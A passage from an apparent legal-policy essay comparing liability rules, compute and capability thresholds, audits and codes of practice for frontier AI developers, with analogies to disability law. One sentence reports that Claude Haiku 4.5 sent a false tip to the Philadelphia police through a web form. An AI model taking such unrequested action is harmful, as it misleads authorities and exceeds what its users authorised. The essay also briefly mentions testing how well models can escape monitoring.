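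Undue hardship requires less of small companies than negligence law does, which may encourage new competitors. It also gives a large company a reason to put its most dangerous model in a small subsidiary. Courts would help prevent this by first deciding whose resources count, a rule the EEOC applies to franchises. But some small developers are independent, and excusing them could move the most dangerous business to the companies with the weakest safeguards.

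Line 5 of the clause limits the damage. A yearly chance of 0.5% is 1 in 200, well above the 1 in 1,000 used earlier as an invented example of an unacceptable risk. The smaller developer could refuse the safeguard but would then have to restrict or withdraw its model. Even with the safeguard, the larger developer's risk would be 1 in 500, so it too would have to restrict its model or find further measures.

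The FRONTIER Act bill would exempt smaller developers from the benefit test. This would save them the cost of continuous assessment, but it would also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model.

The gap between the two developers may be smaller in practice, because a filter's running costs grow with the number of conversations it checks. If the safeguard's whole cost were proportional to revenue, the smaller developer would pay about $8 million, and the first three tests would probably all require it to do so if the danger were the same. The conflict is greatest for fixed costs such as security and testing, which a company has to pay however few customers it has.

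### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes, however careful the developer was. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes this for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The proposed law would apply only to catastrophes, such as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in one event or within any 12 months. It would not displace negligence claims.

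The institute compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which stay dangerous even when people do them carefully. It also argues that victims can't prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence. The proposal would also protect businesses that build on a model by voiding contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others.

Strict liability would not necessarily make developers more careful than the Hand formula does. In the example above, a developer that skips the safeguard would pay victims an average of $500 million a year. If it adopts the safeguard, it would spend $400 million and still pay victims an average of $200 million, for a total of $600 million. A company that only wanted to save money would therefore skip the safeguard.

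The main difference is that the developer, not the victims, would bear the cost of the remaining risk. A developer that earned less than $500 million a year from its model would have a reason to withdraw the model, which it might never have under negligence law. This is a large improvement for victims, provided that the developer can pay.

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability because developers receive only part of the benefit their models provide. Suppose a model earns its developer $450 million a year and gives everyone else benefits worth $5 billion. If strict liability exposed the developer to $500 million in expected claims, it might withdraw the model, and the public would lose far more than it gained. Ramakrishnan also gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. It would be odd to make the developer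 pay for that theft because the model taught well.

The institute's proposal avoids most cases like the second one, because a single theft is not a catastrophe. The first objection still applies, most strongly to models that researchers use to develop medicines or defend computer systems. The institute makes a good point about evidence, but letting juries infer negligence from a clear malfunction would solve part of that problem without making careful developers pay.

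Neither kind of liability works well against a company that can't afford to pay for the damage it causes. A developer with $1 billion in assets can't lose more than $1 billion, so cutting the chance of disaster by 0.3 percentage points is worth only about $3 million to the developer, but $300 million to the public. The developer would have little financial reason to spend $10 million on a safeguard that achieved this. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers would cover. A duty to take the step beforehand doesn't depend on what the company could pay afterwards, although someone still has to enforce it.

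Strict liability has a clearer advantage for published weights, where the clause has little effect after release. Under the institute's proposal, a developer would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by its model, or by versions that others build from it, for five years after release. Before publishing the weights, it would have a strong reason to think about what could happen in those five years.

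## Would fixed technical thresholds do better?

A developer under a reasonable steps duty has to guess how a court will later judge its safeguards. A fixed threshold removes much of that guesswork. If a law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer can check its own records to see whether it is covered. The AI statutes use compute thresholds like this to define which companies they cover. Developers' own safety policies mostly use capability thresholds, which tie the safeguards a model needs to what it can do.

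### Why lawmakers count operations

An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, about 10,000 chips would take a year to perform 10^26 operations. Newer chips are faster, though no chip runs at full speed throughout a training run.

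Heim and Koessler think compute is the best available measure for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny. It is easy to calculate, and a company that supplies the chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. It is a rough indicator of danger, because a model trained on more compute with the same methods is usually more capable. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold will normally end up with a weaker model.

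Developers also know the number early, because they have to budget for a training run before starting it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a law can hardly require care over training data if developers learn only after release that the law applies to them. Knowing early matters most when developers publish a model's weights.

Heim and Koessler wanted compute to serve only as an initial filter. They would let a regulator require some precautions for every model above a compute threshold, as long as developers could drop any that turned out to be unnecessary. Closer testing would then determine which safeguards a model needs.

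### How many models will cross the line?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed the thresholds in existing rules. They expected the computing power used for AI to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 30% to 40% of that computing power to training models for release, then divided that share between large and small models in the proportions they found in data from 2017 to 2023.

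| Line | Public models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

A regulator that could study two models closely would need far more staff to study 81, and many of the 81 would be well behind the best models of 2028. The forecast doesn't directly measure legal workload. For example, European and American rules wouldn't apply to models released only in China, but they might apply to companies that modify somebody else's model.

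Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. If the law covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would be much easier to administer, but a model could drop out of coverage without becoming any less dangerous. Suppose the largest run used 10^27 operations, so that a model trained with 2 × 10^26 is covered. If a rival then trains a model with 3 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26 and the first model is no longer covered. A developer also couldn't be sure in advance whether the law would cover its model, because that would depend on its rivals' plans.

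### Capable models below the line

A fixed line can also miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability using results from 38 benchmarks. Within families of models built by the same methods, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by one. Better methods alone added about 0.297 units a year at the frontier. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

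e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

If that continues, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take

10^26 / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations in a year, and 10^26 / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

The compute needed to train a model with this ability would drop below Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 15 months. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only three families of models, whose yearly gains ranged from none to fiftyfold. At the fiftyfold rate, the drop would take about seven months.

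Anthropic has since provided more direct evidence. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the training that follows the main run. A reply points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

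One model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, so Anthropic may well be covered. But several duties apply to individual models. The FRONTIER Act bill, for instance, requires a large developer's framework to cover each of its "frontier" models, meaning those above 10^26. A 2026 model below the threshold could therefore fall outside the framework even if it were more capable than an older model that is covered.

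The disclosure also suggests that the forecast of 81 models is too high, because it assumes that companies will use much of their growing supply of compute for ever larger training runs. If so, the 10^26 line would be easier to administer than Kumar and Manning feared, but only because some models that ought to be covered would fall below it.

Developers can also deliberately stay under a compute threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, so the small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. The recitals to the EU's AI Act deal with this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The FRONTIER Act bill counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but doesn't mention synthetic data.

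### Would another number work better?

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text after its main training run, so lower is better. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

Unlike compute, loss takes account of more efficient methods, but it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. According to Kaplan's figures in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Companies also measure loss on different text, so their numbers aren't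 directly comparable.

Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety problems. Any single number in a law has this weakness. Developers will improve whatever the law doesn't limit, and they may do so without intending to evade it, because progress is still easier there. Anthropic would instead combine tests of what finished models can do, how well they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models is already done by AI. This combination would measure danger better but be much harder to write into a statute.

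### Who can move the line?

A compute line could keep up with better methods if officials lowered it regularly. But the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act bill only lets the responsible Commerce Department official "increase" the line. It requires a review at least every two years and requires the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are mainly a reason to lower the line, which only Congress could do. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall 36-fold between one review and the next.

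The drafters had a reason to worry about lowering the compute threshold. As chips and methods improve, smaller companies can afford bigger training runs, and Heim and Koessler accept this as an argument for raising a threshold. They would also raise it if experience showed that models just above it were fairly harmless. But the bill protects small companies separately, by tying its heavier duties to revenue and spending, so it could let officials lower the compute threshold without imposing those duties on a start-up.

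Under another, even stricter federal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. European officials have more freedom. They can raise or lower their threshold and also consider other evidence about a model, such as the size of its training data and its benchmark results.

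### Thresholds based on what a model can do

A capability threshold avoids the trouble with efficiency because it is based on what a model can do. The developer names a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping someone with basic technical training to create a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model has that ability, the developer must apply a set of safeguards before releasing it.

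The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a kind of test in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in a weapons attack, some with access to the model and some without. The testers then compare how often each group succeeds. These tests are expensive, so the groups tend to be small. Suppose 5 of 20 novices succeed with the model and 2 of 20 without it (the figures are invented). Even if the model made no difference, chance alone would produce an increase at least that large about one time in five. A developer that wanted to release the model could therefore call the result inconclusive, while a worried regulator could point to the size of the increase and call it a warning.

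Another problem arises when models pass every test. Developers often justify a release by showing that the model cannot do something dangerous, which requires a test that it fails. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that such tests are becoming scarce and suggests using problems nobody has solved. Unsolved problems work well for finding the limits of a model's mathematical ability, but they are less useful for assessing weapons risks, because a model that only repeats what experts already know could still help a novice a great deal.

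Each company also chooses its own thresholds and usually runs its own tests. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide whether it covered them, and many concluded that it didn't. A capability threshold risks the same result if the test is optional or private.

### An attempt at common thresholds

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and tried to derive common minimums. They worried that if one company set a weaker threshold, its competitors would feel pressure to do the same.

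The companies' thresholds for cyberattacks differed. Google DeepMind's depended on how much additional harm a model would cause, while OpenAI's "High" level depended on what the model could do, such as attacking a reasonably well-defended network from start to finish. The two described roughly the same level of danger, but a model could meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold.

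To make them comparable, Anterola and colleagues converted each threshold into expected harm. For one type of attack,

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

In an invented example, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success does $100,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million. If a model raises attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 1.5%, the total becomes $18 million, so the model adds $8 million. The method also adjusts for how a developer releases the model, so the same ability counts for more in downloadable weights than in a service open only to approved customers.

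This improves on a bare list of abilities because it connects the threshold to the harm that the law is meant to prevent. But the inputs are weak. Anterola and colleagues chose many of them as illustrations, and their starting estimate of the world's yearly cybercrime losses, about $500 billion, has a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number. They did find a workable minimum for AI that automates AI research, based on whether a model speeds up progress beyond its usual trend.

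So the method works worst for biological weapons, where a fixed threshold would be most welcome. A numerical threshold can't trigger safeguards until people agree on the number. A reasonable steps duty would face the same lack of evidence, but it could still require an inexpensive filter if the filter was worth having under almost any plausible estimate of the danger.

### Compared with what?

Companies increasingly ask how much risk a model adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can produce a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk keeps growing but no single release looks alarming. Suppose a policy lets each new model be up to 10% riskier than the last. After ten releases that each met this limit, the newest model could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original.

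Older safety fields use fixed levels instead. Ziosi and colleagues note that British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Line 5 of the clause proposed earlier requires a developer to restrict or withdraw a model when an unacceptable risk remains, so it needs fixed levels like these. Regulators can estimate the risk from a nuclear plant because it has a known design and does one job. A general-purpose model has neither advantage, so any levels for AI would have to be rough at first.

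The baseline for a reasonable steps duty can also shift. If a court excuses a developer because similar models are already available for download, each release makes the next one easier to excuse. Legislators could limit this by fixing the baseline at a particular date, or by asking what would happen if every developer in the same position made the same choice.

### Ramps, doors and websites

Disability law uses fixed technical rules for problems that recur in much the same form. The U.S. Justice Department's *2010 ADA Standards for Accessible Design* require most doorways to have a clear width of at least 32 inches, and ramps to rise no more than one inch for every 12 inches of length. An architect can check a drawing against these numbers before construction starts, when a wider door costs almost nothing. The numbers stay useful because wheelchairs and buildings change slowly.

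A building with 32-inch doorways can comply and still exclude someone whose wheelchair is unusually wide. If that person works there, the employer still has to consider an accommodation, such as widening the door or moving the person's desk. For existing buildings open to the public, the ADA uses a standard, requiring businesses to remove barriers where this is "readily achievable". The law thus has exact rules for new buildings, where changes are cheap, and relies more on judgement for existing ones, where changes can be very expensive.

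Websites change faster, and the American rules for them have had more trouble. In April 2024 the Justice Department required state and local governments to follow version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international technical standard. Most of its criteria are precise. For example, ordinary text must have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 against its background, and software can check this in seconds.

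Governments serving at least 50,000 people originally had until April 2026 to comply, and smaller ones until April 2027. Shortly before the first deadline, the department postponed both by a year, to 26 April 2027 and 26 April 2028. Version 2.1 dates from June 2018, and version 2.2 came out six months before the department adopted the rule. By the time the smaller governments have to comply, the criteria they must meet will be almost ten years old.

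An old contrast ratio still helps people read, so the delay does limited damage, but a list of AI safeguards from 2018 would be nearly worthless today. Even a list from early 2025 might require the expensive first version of the safeguard classifiers.

The web rule partly addresses this by letting governments use a different method if it gives people equal or better access. It also excuses governments from steps that would impose undue burdens, but they must still do whatever they can without incurring such burdens. AI rules could borrow both provisions. For example, a rule might set how well a filter has to perform in a regulator's test and leave the developer to choose the design.

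### Comparing the options

| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Reasonable steps duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | High, and available before training | Moderate, because results depend on the test and on who runs it | Low at first, but better as decisions and guidance build up |
| Updating | Goes out of date quickly, and often needs legislation to fix | The named ability can stay the same, but tests wear out | Follows new evidence and prices without new legislation |
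| Evasion | Distil, use more efficient methods, or stop just short of the line | Choose weak tests or define the ability narrowly | Exaggerate costs, dispute benefits, or avoid looking for problems |
| Cost to administer | Low | High for each model | High for each disputed safeguard |
| Fit to new risks | Poor, because the number does not identify the danger | Poor until somebody names the ability and builds a test | Good once somebody notices the risk |

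The difference in the last row probably matters most after release. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed no unusual ability to send its false tip to the Philadelphia police, since almost any AI agent can fill in a web form. A threshold for weapons or cyberattacks would not have caught it. The chatbot suits mostly involve harms to vulnerable users, which those thresholds don't measure either.

But the harm done by uncertainty is easy to underrate. A developer that can't tell what a court will require may hold back a useful model, or pay for lawyers and paperwork when the money would have done more good in its safety team. Small companies suffer most from this. If a safeguard is obvious and everyone needs it, arguing about it case by case is wasteful, as Kaplow's point about frequent situations would suggest.

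### Using all three together

A law could combine these forms, with a threshold to determine which developers it covers, a reasonable steps duty to determine what they must do, and a short list of fixed measures as a minimum.

The FRONTIER Act bill already has a version of each part: thresholds for coverage, a flexible definition of acceptable mitigation, and minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks. Officials would have 180 days to write those requirements. But the requirements would govern only the framework, so developers would still have no duty to reach the acceptable level of mitigation.

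The threshold for which models a law covers is easier to set when crossing it triggers a standard rather than fixed requirements. If crossing it triggers a fixed list of expensive safeguards, covering a harmless model by mistake wastes a lot of money. Under a reasonable steps duty, the developer of a harmless model would owe very little beyond keeping records and answering proposals. Legislators could therefore set the threshold lower and accept that it would cover some models unnecessarily.

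They should also avoid relying on the compute of a single model. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though most individual Claude models now stay below 10^26. A leading developer that trains smaller models still runs many experiments, so it would find it harder to keep its total spending below a threshold than to keep any one training run below one. The bill measures this spending, but only for companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. It would be better to cover developers that cross either threshold.

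A revenue threshold alone would not be enough. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that an earlier draft would have exempted a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, however powerful its models. The bill fixed this by applying its basic duties to anyone who crosses the compute threshold. A small company that built a dangerous model with little compute or money could still fall below both compute and spending thresholds, so a regulator would need the power to extend the duties to a developer when there was good evidence of what its model could do.

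The fixed minimum should contain only measures that nearly every covered developer needs and that an outsider can check. Good candidates would be logs of what AI agents do on live websites, a channel for researchers to report weaknesses, and a deadline for answering those reports. Safeguard classifiers are now cheap, so the minimum could also include a basic filter for large hosted services. For models with published weights, it could include only steps taken before release, such as testing.

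Minimum technical thresholds can easily become maximums, because once a developer has met all of them, its lawyers will argue that nobody can reasonably expect more. Courts could treat compliance as only evidence of reasonable care, as they usually do with industry standards. That would keep developers alert but give them little reward for complying.

As a compromise, Britain's *Equality Act 2010 (Disability) Regulations 2010* exempt a service provider from having to alter a feature that helps people get into or use a building, such as a ramp, if the feature meets the official design guidance. The exemption lasts ten years from when the feature was built and covers only that feature, so the provider may still have to change something else.

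Ten years of protection would be far too long for an AI filter, but one year might be about right. A developer whose filter passed the regulator's test could plan for a year without having to defend its choice of filter. It would still have to take reasonable steps against every other risk, and the protection should end early if somebody finds a reliable way past the filter.

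## Who would judge whether a developer had done enough?

In the ADA's first decade, the best predictor of whether a disabled worker would win an appeal was the court that heard it. Ruth Colker, a law professor, studied about 730 appeal decisions from 1992 to 2000 under the employment part of the Act. Ohio State University's *Federal Appeals Courts Hostile To Employment Discrimination Suits Under ADA* (2001) reports that defendants won between 83% and 89% of these appeals each year. In the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, Maryland and three other states, a worker with a typical case had a 2.8% chance of winning.

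Workers did no better in the trial courts, where employers won 94% of cases, according to an earlier study by Colker cited in Hoffman (2008), *Settling the Matter*. When employers appealed, they had the whole judgment overturned in 42% of cases and the damages reduced in another 17.5%. Workers who appealed won a reversal in only 12%, compared with 34% for workers who appealed under Title VII, the law on race, sex and religious discrimination. Colker concluded that the appeal courts were hostile to disabled workers.

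But most disputes never reach a ruling, and Hoffman argues that employers were reasonably responsive in settlements, in talks run by the EEOC and when employees simply asked. Early rulings affect these settlements. Cox (2019) found that an employee who won an initial ruling in an accommodation case had a more than 72% chance of settling it. Colker's figures therefore show outcomes when employers litigated to the end, not how often employers complied. They may be more relevant to AI than to ordinary workplaces, because a large developer can afford to litigate to the end.

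### What changed after 2008

Many of these workers lost because the courts decided they were not disabled. In one case, United Airlines rejected twin sisters as pilots because they were severely short-sighted. The Supreme Court held that they had no disability because glasses corrected their sight. Congress rejected this reasoning in amendments that took effect in January 2009 and told courts to interpret "disability" broadly.

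The amendments did not apply to older disputes, so for a few years courts applied both versions of the law. Befort (2013), in *An Empirical Analysis of Case Outcomes Under the ADA Amendments Act*, compared the outcomes. Under the new version, employers won less often by arguing that a worker was not disabled, but more often by arguing that the worker was not qualified for the job. Workers gained more from the first change than they lost from the second. Befort suspects that judges were still uneasy about accommodation requests. Alternatively, claims with weak evidence on qualifications may have failed earlier under the old version, on the definition of disability.

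Some courts don't seem to have noticed the change. Porter (2019), in *Explaining “Not Disabled” Cases Ten Years After the ADAAA*, reviewed 976 rulings from 2014 to 2018 on whether somebody was disabled, and thought that 210 (22%) wrongly went against the worker. In some of these cases, neither the judge nor the lawyers appeared to know that Congress had amended the Act. The count depends on one scholar's view of the right answer, but applying a test that Congress has abolished is hard to defend.

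Judges also change their minds when they see that something works. The share of federal rulings on remote work as an accommodation that employers won fell from 70% in the two years to February 2019 to nearly 60% in the two years to mid-2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Covid’s Remote Work Experience Is Slowly Changing Disability Law* (2023). That is a small shift, considering how many people had just spent a year or more working from home. Shu (2026) argues that courts still defer too much to employers' judgement and blanket policies.

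A judge who defers to an employer about office attendance will probably defer even more to an AI developer about what its filters can do. A reasonable steps duty for AI therefore needs a decision-maker that can check such claims itself.

### Why few people use the British duty

Lawson and Orchard sort the obstacles to Britain's anticipatory duty into problems of visibility, uncertainty and enforcement.

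The duty is hard to find in the Equality Act. No heading mentions it, and a reader has to combine section 20 with changes of wording in a schedule near the back. In 2019 a parliamentary committee left it out of a list of the Act's proactive duties, although the same committee had stressed the duty's importance in 2017.

The uncertainty is about what "reasonable" requires and how far a provider must respond to one person's unexpected needs. The High Court's decision in *Asiimwe* has since partly settled the second question.

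Enforcement is the most serious problem. A disabled customer has to sue in an ordinary county court (or a sheriff court in Scotland), where the loser may have to pay the winner's costs. Lawson and Orchard report that the Equality and Human Rights Commission spent an average of about £28,000 on each discrimination case it supported. Damages are often lower than the cost of the case. One solicitor estimated that only about 100 discrimination cases a year reach these courts, so judges get little practice with them. The courts don't routinely publish their decisions, so other providers can't learn from them.

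Visibility would matter much less for AI, because perhaps fifteen companies would owe the duty and all of them have lawyers. But the duty would be harder to enforce than the one owed to disabled customers, who at least know when a service has failed them.

British courts can order a provider to make a change. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Allen* (2009), the Court of Appeal upheld an order to install a platform lift so that wheelchair users could get into a bank. Such orders seem to be rare. A claimant can ask for one only after suffering a disadvantage, so nobody can use the duty to stop a company from building something inaccessible.

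### The incentive not to look

A duty can also lead people to avoid whatever triggers it. For example, an employer can avoid having to accommodate disabled workers by not hiring them. Acemoglu and Angrist (2001), in *Consequences of Employment Protection?*, found signs of this after the ADA. Employment fell sharply among disabled men of all working ages and disabled women under 40, which NBER's *Consequences of the Americans With Disabilities Act* (1998) calls a clear break from past trends. The ADA seemed to reduce hiring of disabled people but not to affect how many left their jobs, and the effects were larger in states with more discrimination charges.

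Other economists dispute how much of the fall the ADA caused. Christine Jolls and J.J. Prescott compared states that already had their own disability laws with states that didn't, as NBER's *Did the ADA Reduce Employment of the Disabled?* explains. If the duty to accommodate caused the fall, employment should have fallen most where that duty was new. Jolls and Prescott found this pattern immediately after the ADA, but the later decline seemed to have other causes. Julie Hotchkiss argued that much of the apparent fall came from a change in who counted as disabled, because more people outside the workforce began to report a disability. Shu reports that the employment rate of disabled workers is now historically high because of remote work. There is fairly good evidence of an early effect on hiring but only weak evidence of a lasting one.

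The Mercatus Center's *Boosting Employment for People with Disabilities* describes an experiment by the law professor Jennifer Shinall in which many employers hesitated to hire a disabled person because they did not know what accommodation would cost. The same employers would spend a considerable amount on somebody who already worked for them. So uncertainty about the cost may deter employers more than the cost itself.

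Although an AI developer will always have users, it can choose not to test its model or monitor how they use it. The clause's "ought to know" wording makes that choice less attractive, but someone still has to discover that the developer hadn't done either.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let t be the cost of a test, p the chance that the model has a serious problem, and m the cost of fixing it. Let q be the chance that somebody else discovers the problem if the developer doesn't look, and F the penalty for not having looked. Looking is the cheaper choice if

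t + p × m < p × q × (m + F).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a test costs $1 million, the chance of a problem is 20%, and a fix costs $20 million. Testing and fixing any problem found then costs the developer $5 million on average. A developer that doesn't test pays for the fix, plus a penalty, only if outsiders find the problem. If they would find it 10% of the time, the penalty has to exceed $230 million before testing is cheaper. If they would find it half the time, the penalty has to exceed only $30 million. The FRONTIER Act bill would set its main penalties at up to $1 million a day for each violation. At the maximum rate for one violation, fines would take about eight months to reach the higher amount and one month to reach the lower.

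Raising the chance of discovery therefore looks more practical than raising fines. A regulator could run surprise tests, and the law could protect researchers who probe models in good faith. Legislators could also make some tests compulsory, so that a developer saves nothing by skipping them. When a developer has kept no logs, a court should assume that they would have contained evidence of the problem. A company that finds a problem and reports it promptly should pay a much smaller fine than one whose problem is found by an outsider, because otherwise companies would have a reason not to look.

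None of this works if the outsiders are also slow or easily satisfied with excuses, so the choice of judge affects what developers do long before a case begins.

### Leaving it to the courts

Courts are independent and can make a company hand over documents it would prefer to keep private. But they mostly act after harm has occurred, and a judge who hears one AI case every few years will rely on whatever experts the two sides bring.

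They are also reluctant to supervise a vague order, as the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) discovered. A file-sharing program on a billing manager's computer at LabMD, a medical testing laboratory in Georgia, exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, decided that the company's poor security was an unfair practice and ordered it to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect people's information.

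In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order because it did not tell LabMD to do, or stop doing, anything in particular. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness was unlawful. They imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD had left out some safeguard. The two sides' experts would disagree about whether a reasonable programme needed it. Because the order would not mention the safeguard, the judge could not fairly punish LabMD for leaving it out.

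This does not prevent a legislature from imposing a reasonable steps duty. Negligence law already holds people to a standard of reasonable care, and the court did not question that. The difficulty arises when someone has broken the duty and a court orders them to fix the problem, with penalties if they disobey. A judge can enforce an order to install a platform lift, but not an order to be reasonable from now on.

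The clause has the advantage of dealing with one step at a time. A regulator that thinks a developer has done too little would have to name the missing step, such as installing, by 1 March, a filter that blocks at least 95% of a given set of attacks. The developer could show that a different filter works equally well. If the filter later stops working, the regulator would have to issue a new order. This is slower than a general command to stay safe, but the order is more likely to survive an appeal.

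*LabMD* was also slow. A security company found the file in 2008, the FTC brought its complaint in 2013, and the appeal court ruled in 2018, four years after LabMD had stopped testing samples. At that pace, a court would decide whether a developer should have added a filter to a model years after people had stopped using it.

### Leaving it to a regulator

A regulator can act before anybody is hurt. It can also hire specialists and compare all the developers' costs and safeguards with one another.

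But a regulator depends on the government of the day. Colker's *The A in DEIA* describes how federal enforcement of disability rights has weakened since 2025. The Department of Education paused work on discrimination complaints, then resumed work on those about disability. The administration withdrew some ADA guidance from its website. The part of the Justice Department that enforces the ADA got a new mission statement, which lists executive orders on other subjects as its priorities. Employers' duties stayed the same throughout, but they protect disabled people less when nobody is likely to enforce them.

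Enforcement also depends on funding. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget fell by 75% between 2010 and 2016, according to Lawson and Orchard. Its core funding in 2015–16 was £17.1 million to cover every kind of discrimination, less than the £21.2 million the old Disability Rights Commission received for disability alone in 2006–07. The commission can challenge unlawful conduct without waiting for an individual to sue, but parliamentary committees have criticised it for seldom doing so.

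Fees could protect an AI regulator from the same problem. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act bill would charge large developers enough to pay for a public register of them. Legislators could extend the fees to cover testing and enforcement. The companies might then expect some influence in return, so the law should fix the fee and not let them negotiate it.

### Leaving it to licensed auditors

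Governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, which is one reason to use private auditors. California passed laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act bill would use auditors in different ways.

Under the engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

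An Illinois auditor checks only whether the developer has complied with the statute and its own framework. This makes the audit cheap and predictable, like an audit of a company's accounts, but it can't show whether the developer took reasonable steps.

Under the federal bill, independent verification organisations would assess whether a very large developer's safeguards reached the acceptable level, which is close to asking whether the developer had done enough. To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan of its tests and methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence if technology made those methods obsolete. Each report would go to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first. Officials could also read the unredacted report and order another assessment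 to check its findings.

The weak point is that the developer chooses and pays its assessor. An assessor with four clients of equal size could lose a quarter of its income by upsetting one of them, and that developer can look for a more lenient one. The bill leaves most of the rules on conflicts of interest to later regulations. It would be safer for the regulator to assign assessors to developers and rotate them every few years.

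It may also be hard to find assessors who qualify, because a strict independence test could exclude experts with past ties to the leading developers. The bill's drafters seem to have worried about this, since they ask for a yearly official report on whether there are enough assessors and how independent they are.

The bill would also protect assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The only exception is for death or serious injury that an assessor caused through wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. There is a reasonable argument for this, since few firms would certify a frontier model if one mistake could cost them billions. But an assessor that was merely careless would owe the victims nothing. It could lose its licence, which is a serious threat only if the department is willing to revoke it.

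The three kinds of judge could share the work. Auditors are best placed to collect evidence, since they can spend weeks inside the company. A regulator should decide which steps were reasonable, because it doesn't depend on the developer for fees and can treat every developer alike. Courts should hear appeals and check that the regulator followed the law. When the danger is serious, the regulator's decision should take effect while an appeal is pending. Otherwise, a developer could delay a safeguard by several years just by appealing.

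### Codes of practice

Even a good regulator would leave developers unsure what they had to do if it only decided cases one by one. It can use a code of practice to tell them in advance what it is likely to expect.

British courts have to take a statutory equality code into account wherever it seems relevant. A provider can follow the code and still lose, or ignore it and still win, but the provider at least knows which factors the judge will consider. British health and safety law gives some codes more weight. In a criminal case, a company that did not follow an approved code has to show that it met its legal duty in another way.

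That second version would suit AI quite well. Suppose a code recommended using a second model to check suspicious conversations. Most developers would do so. A developer with a better method could use it instead, but would have to prove that it worked. The code would also ease the problem in Shinall's experiment, because developers could estimate their costs before committing themselves.

Lawson and Orchard make a similar case for more detailed rules under the anticipatory duty. A House of Lords committee had rejected such rules to keep the duty flexible. Lawson and Orchard reply that flexibility matters most when an employer deals with one person's needs, and less when a provider plans for a whole group. An AI developer also plans mostly for whole groups, such as people trying to make weapons.

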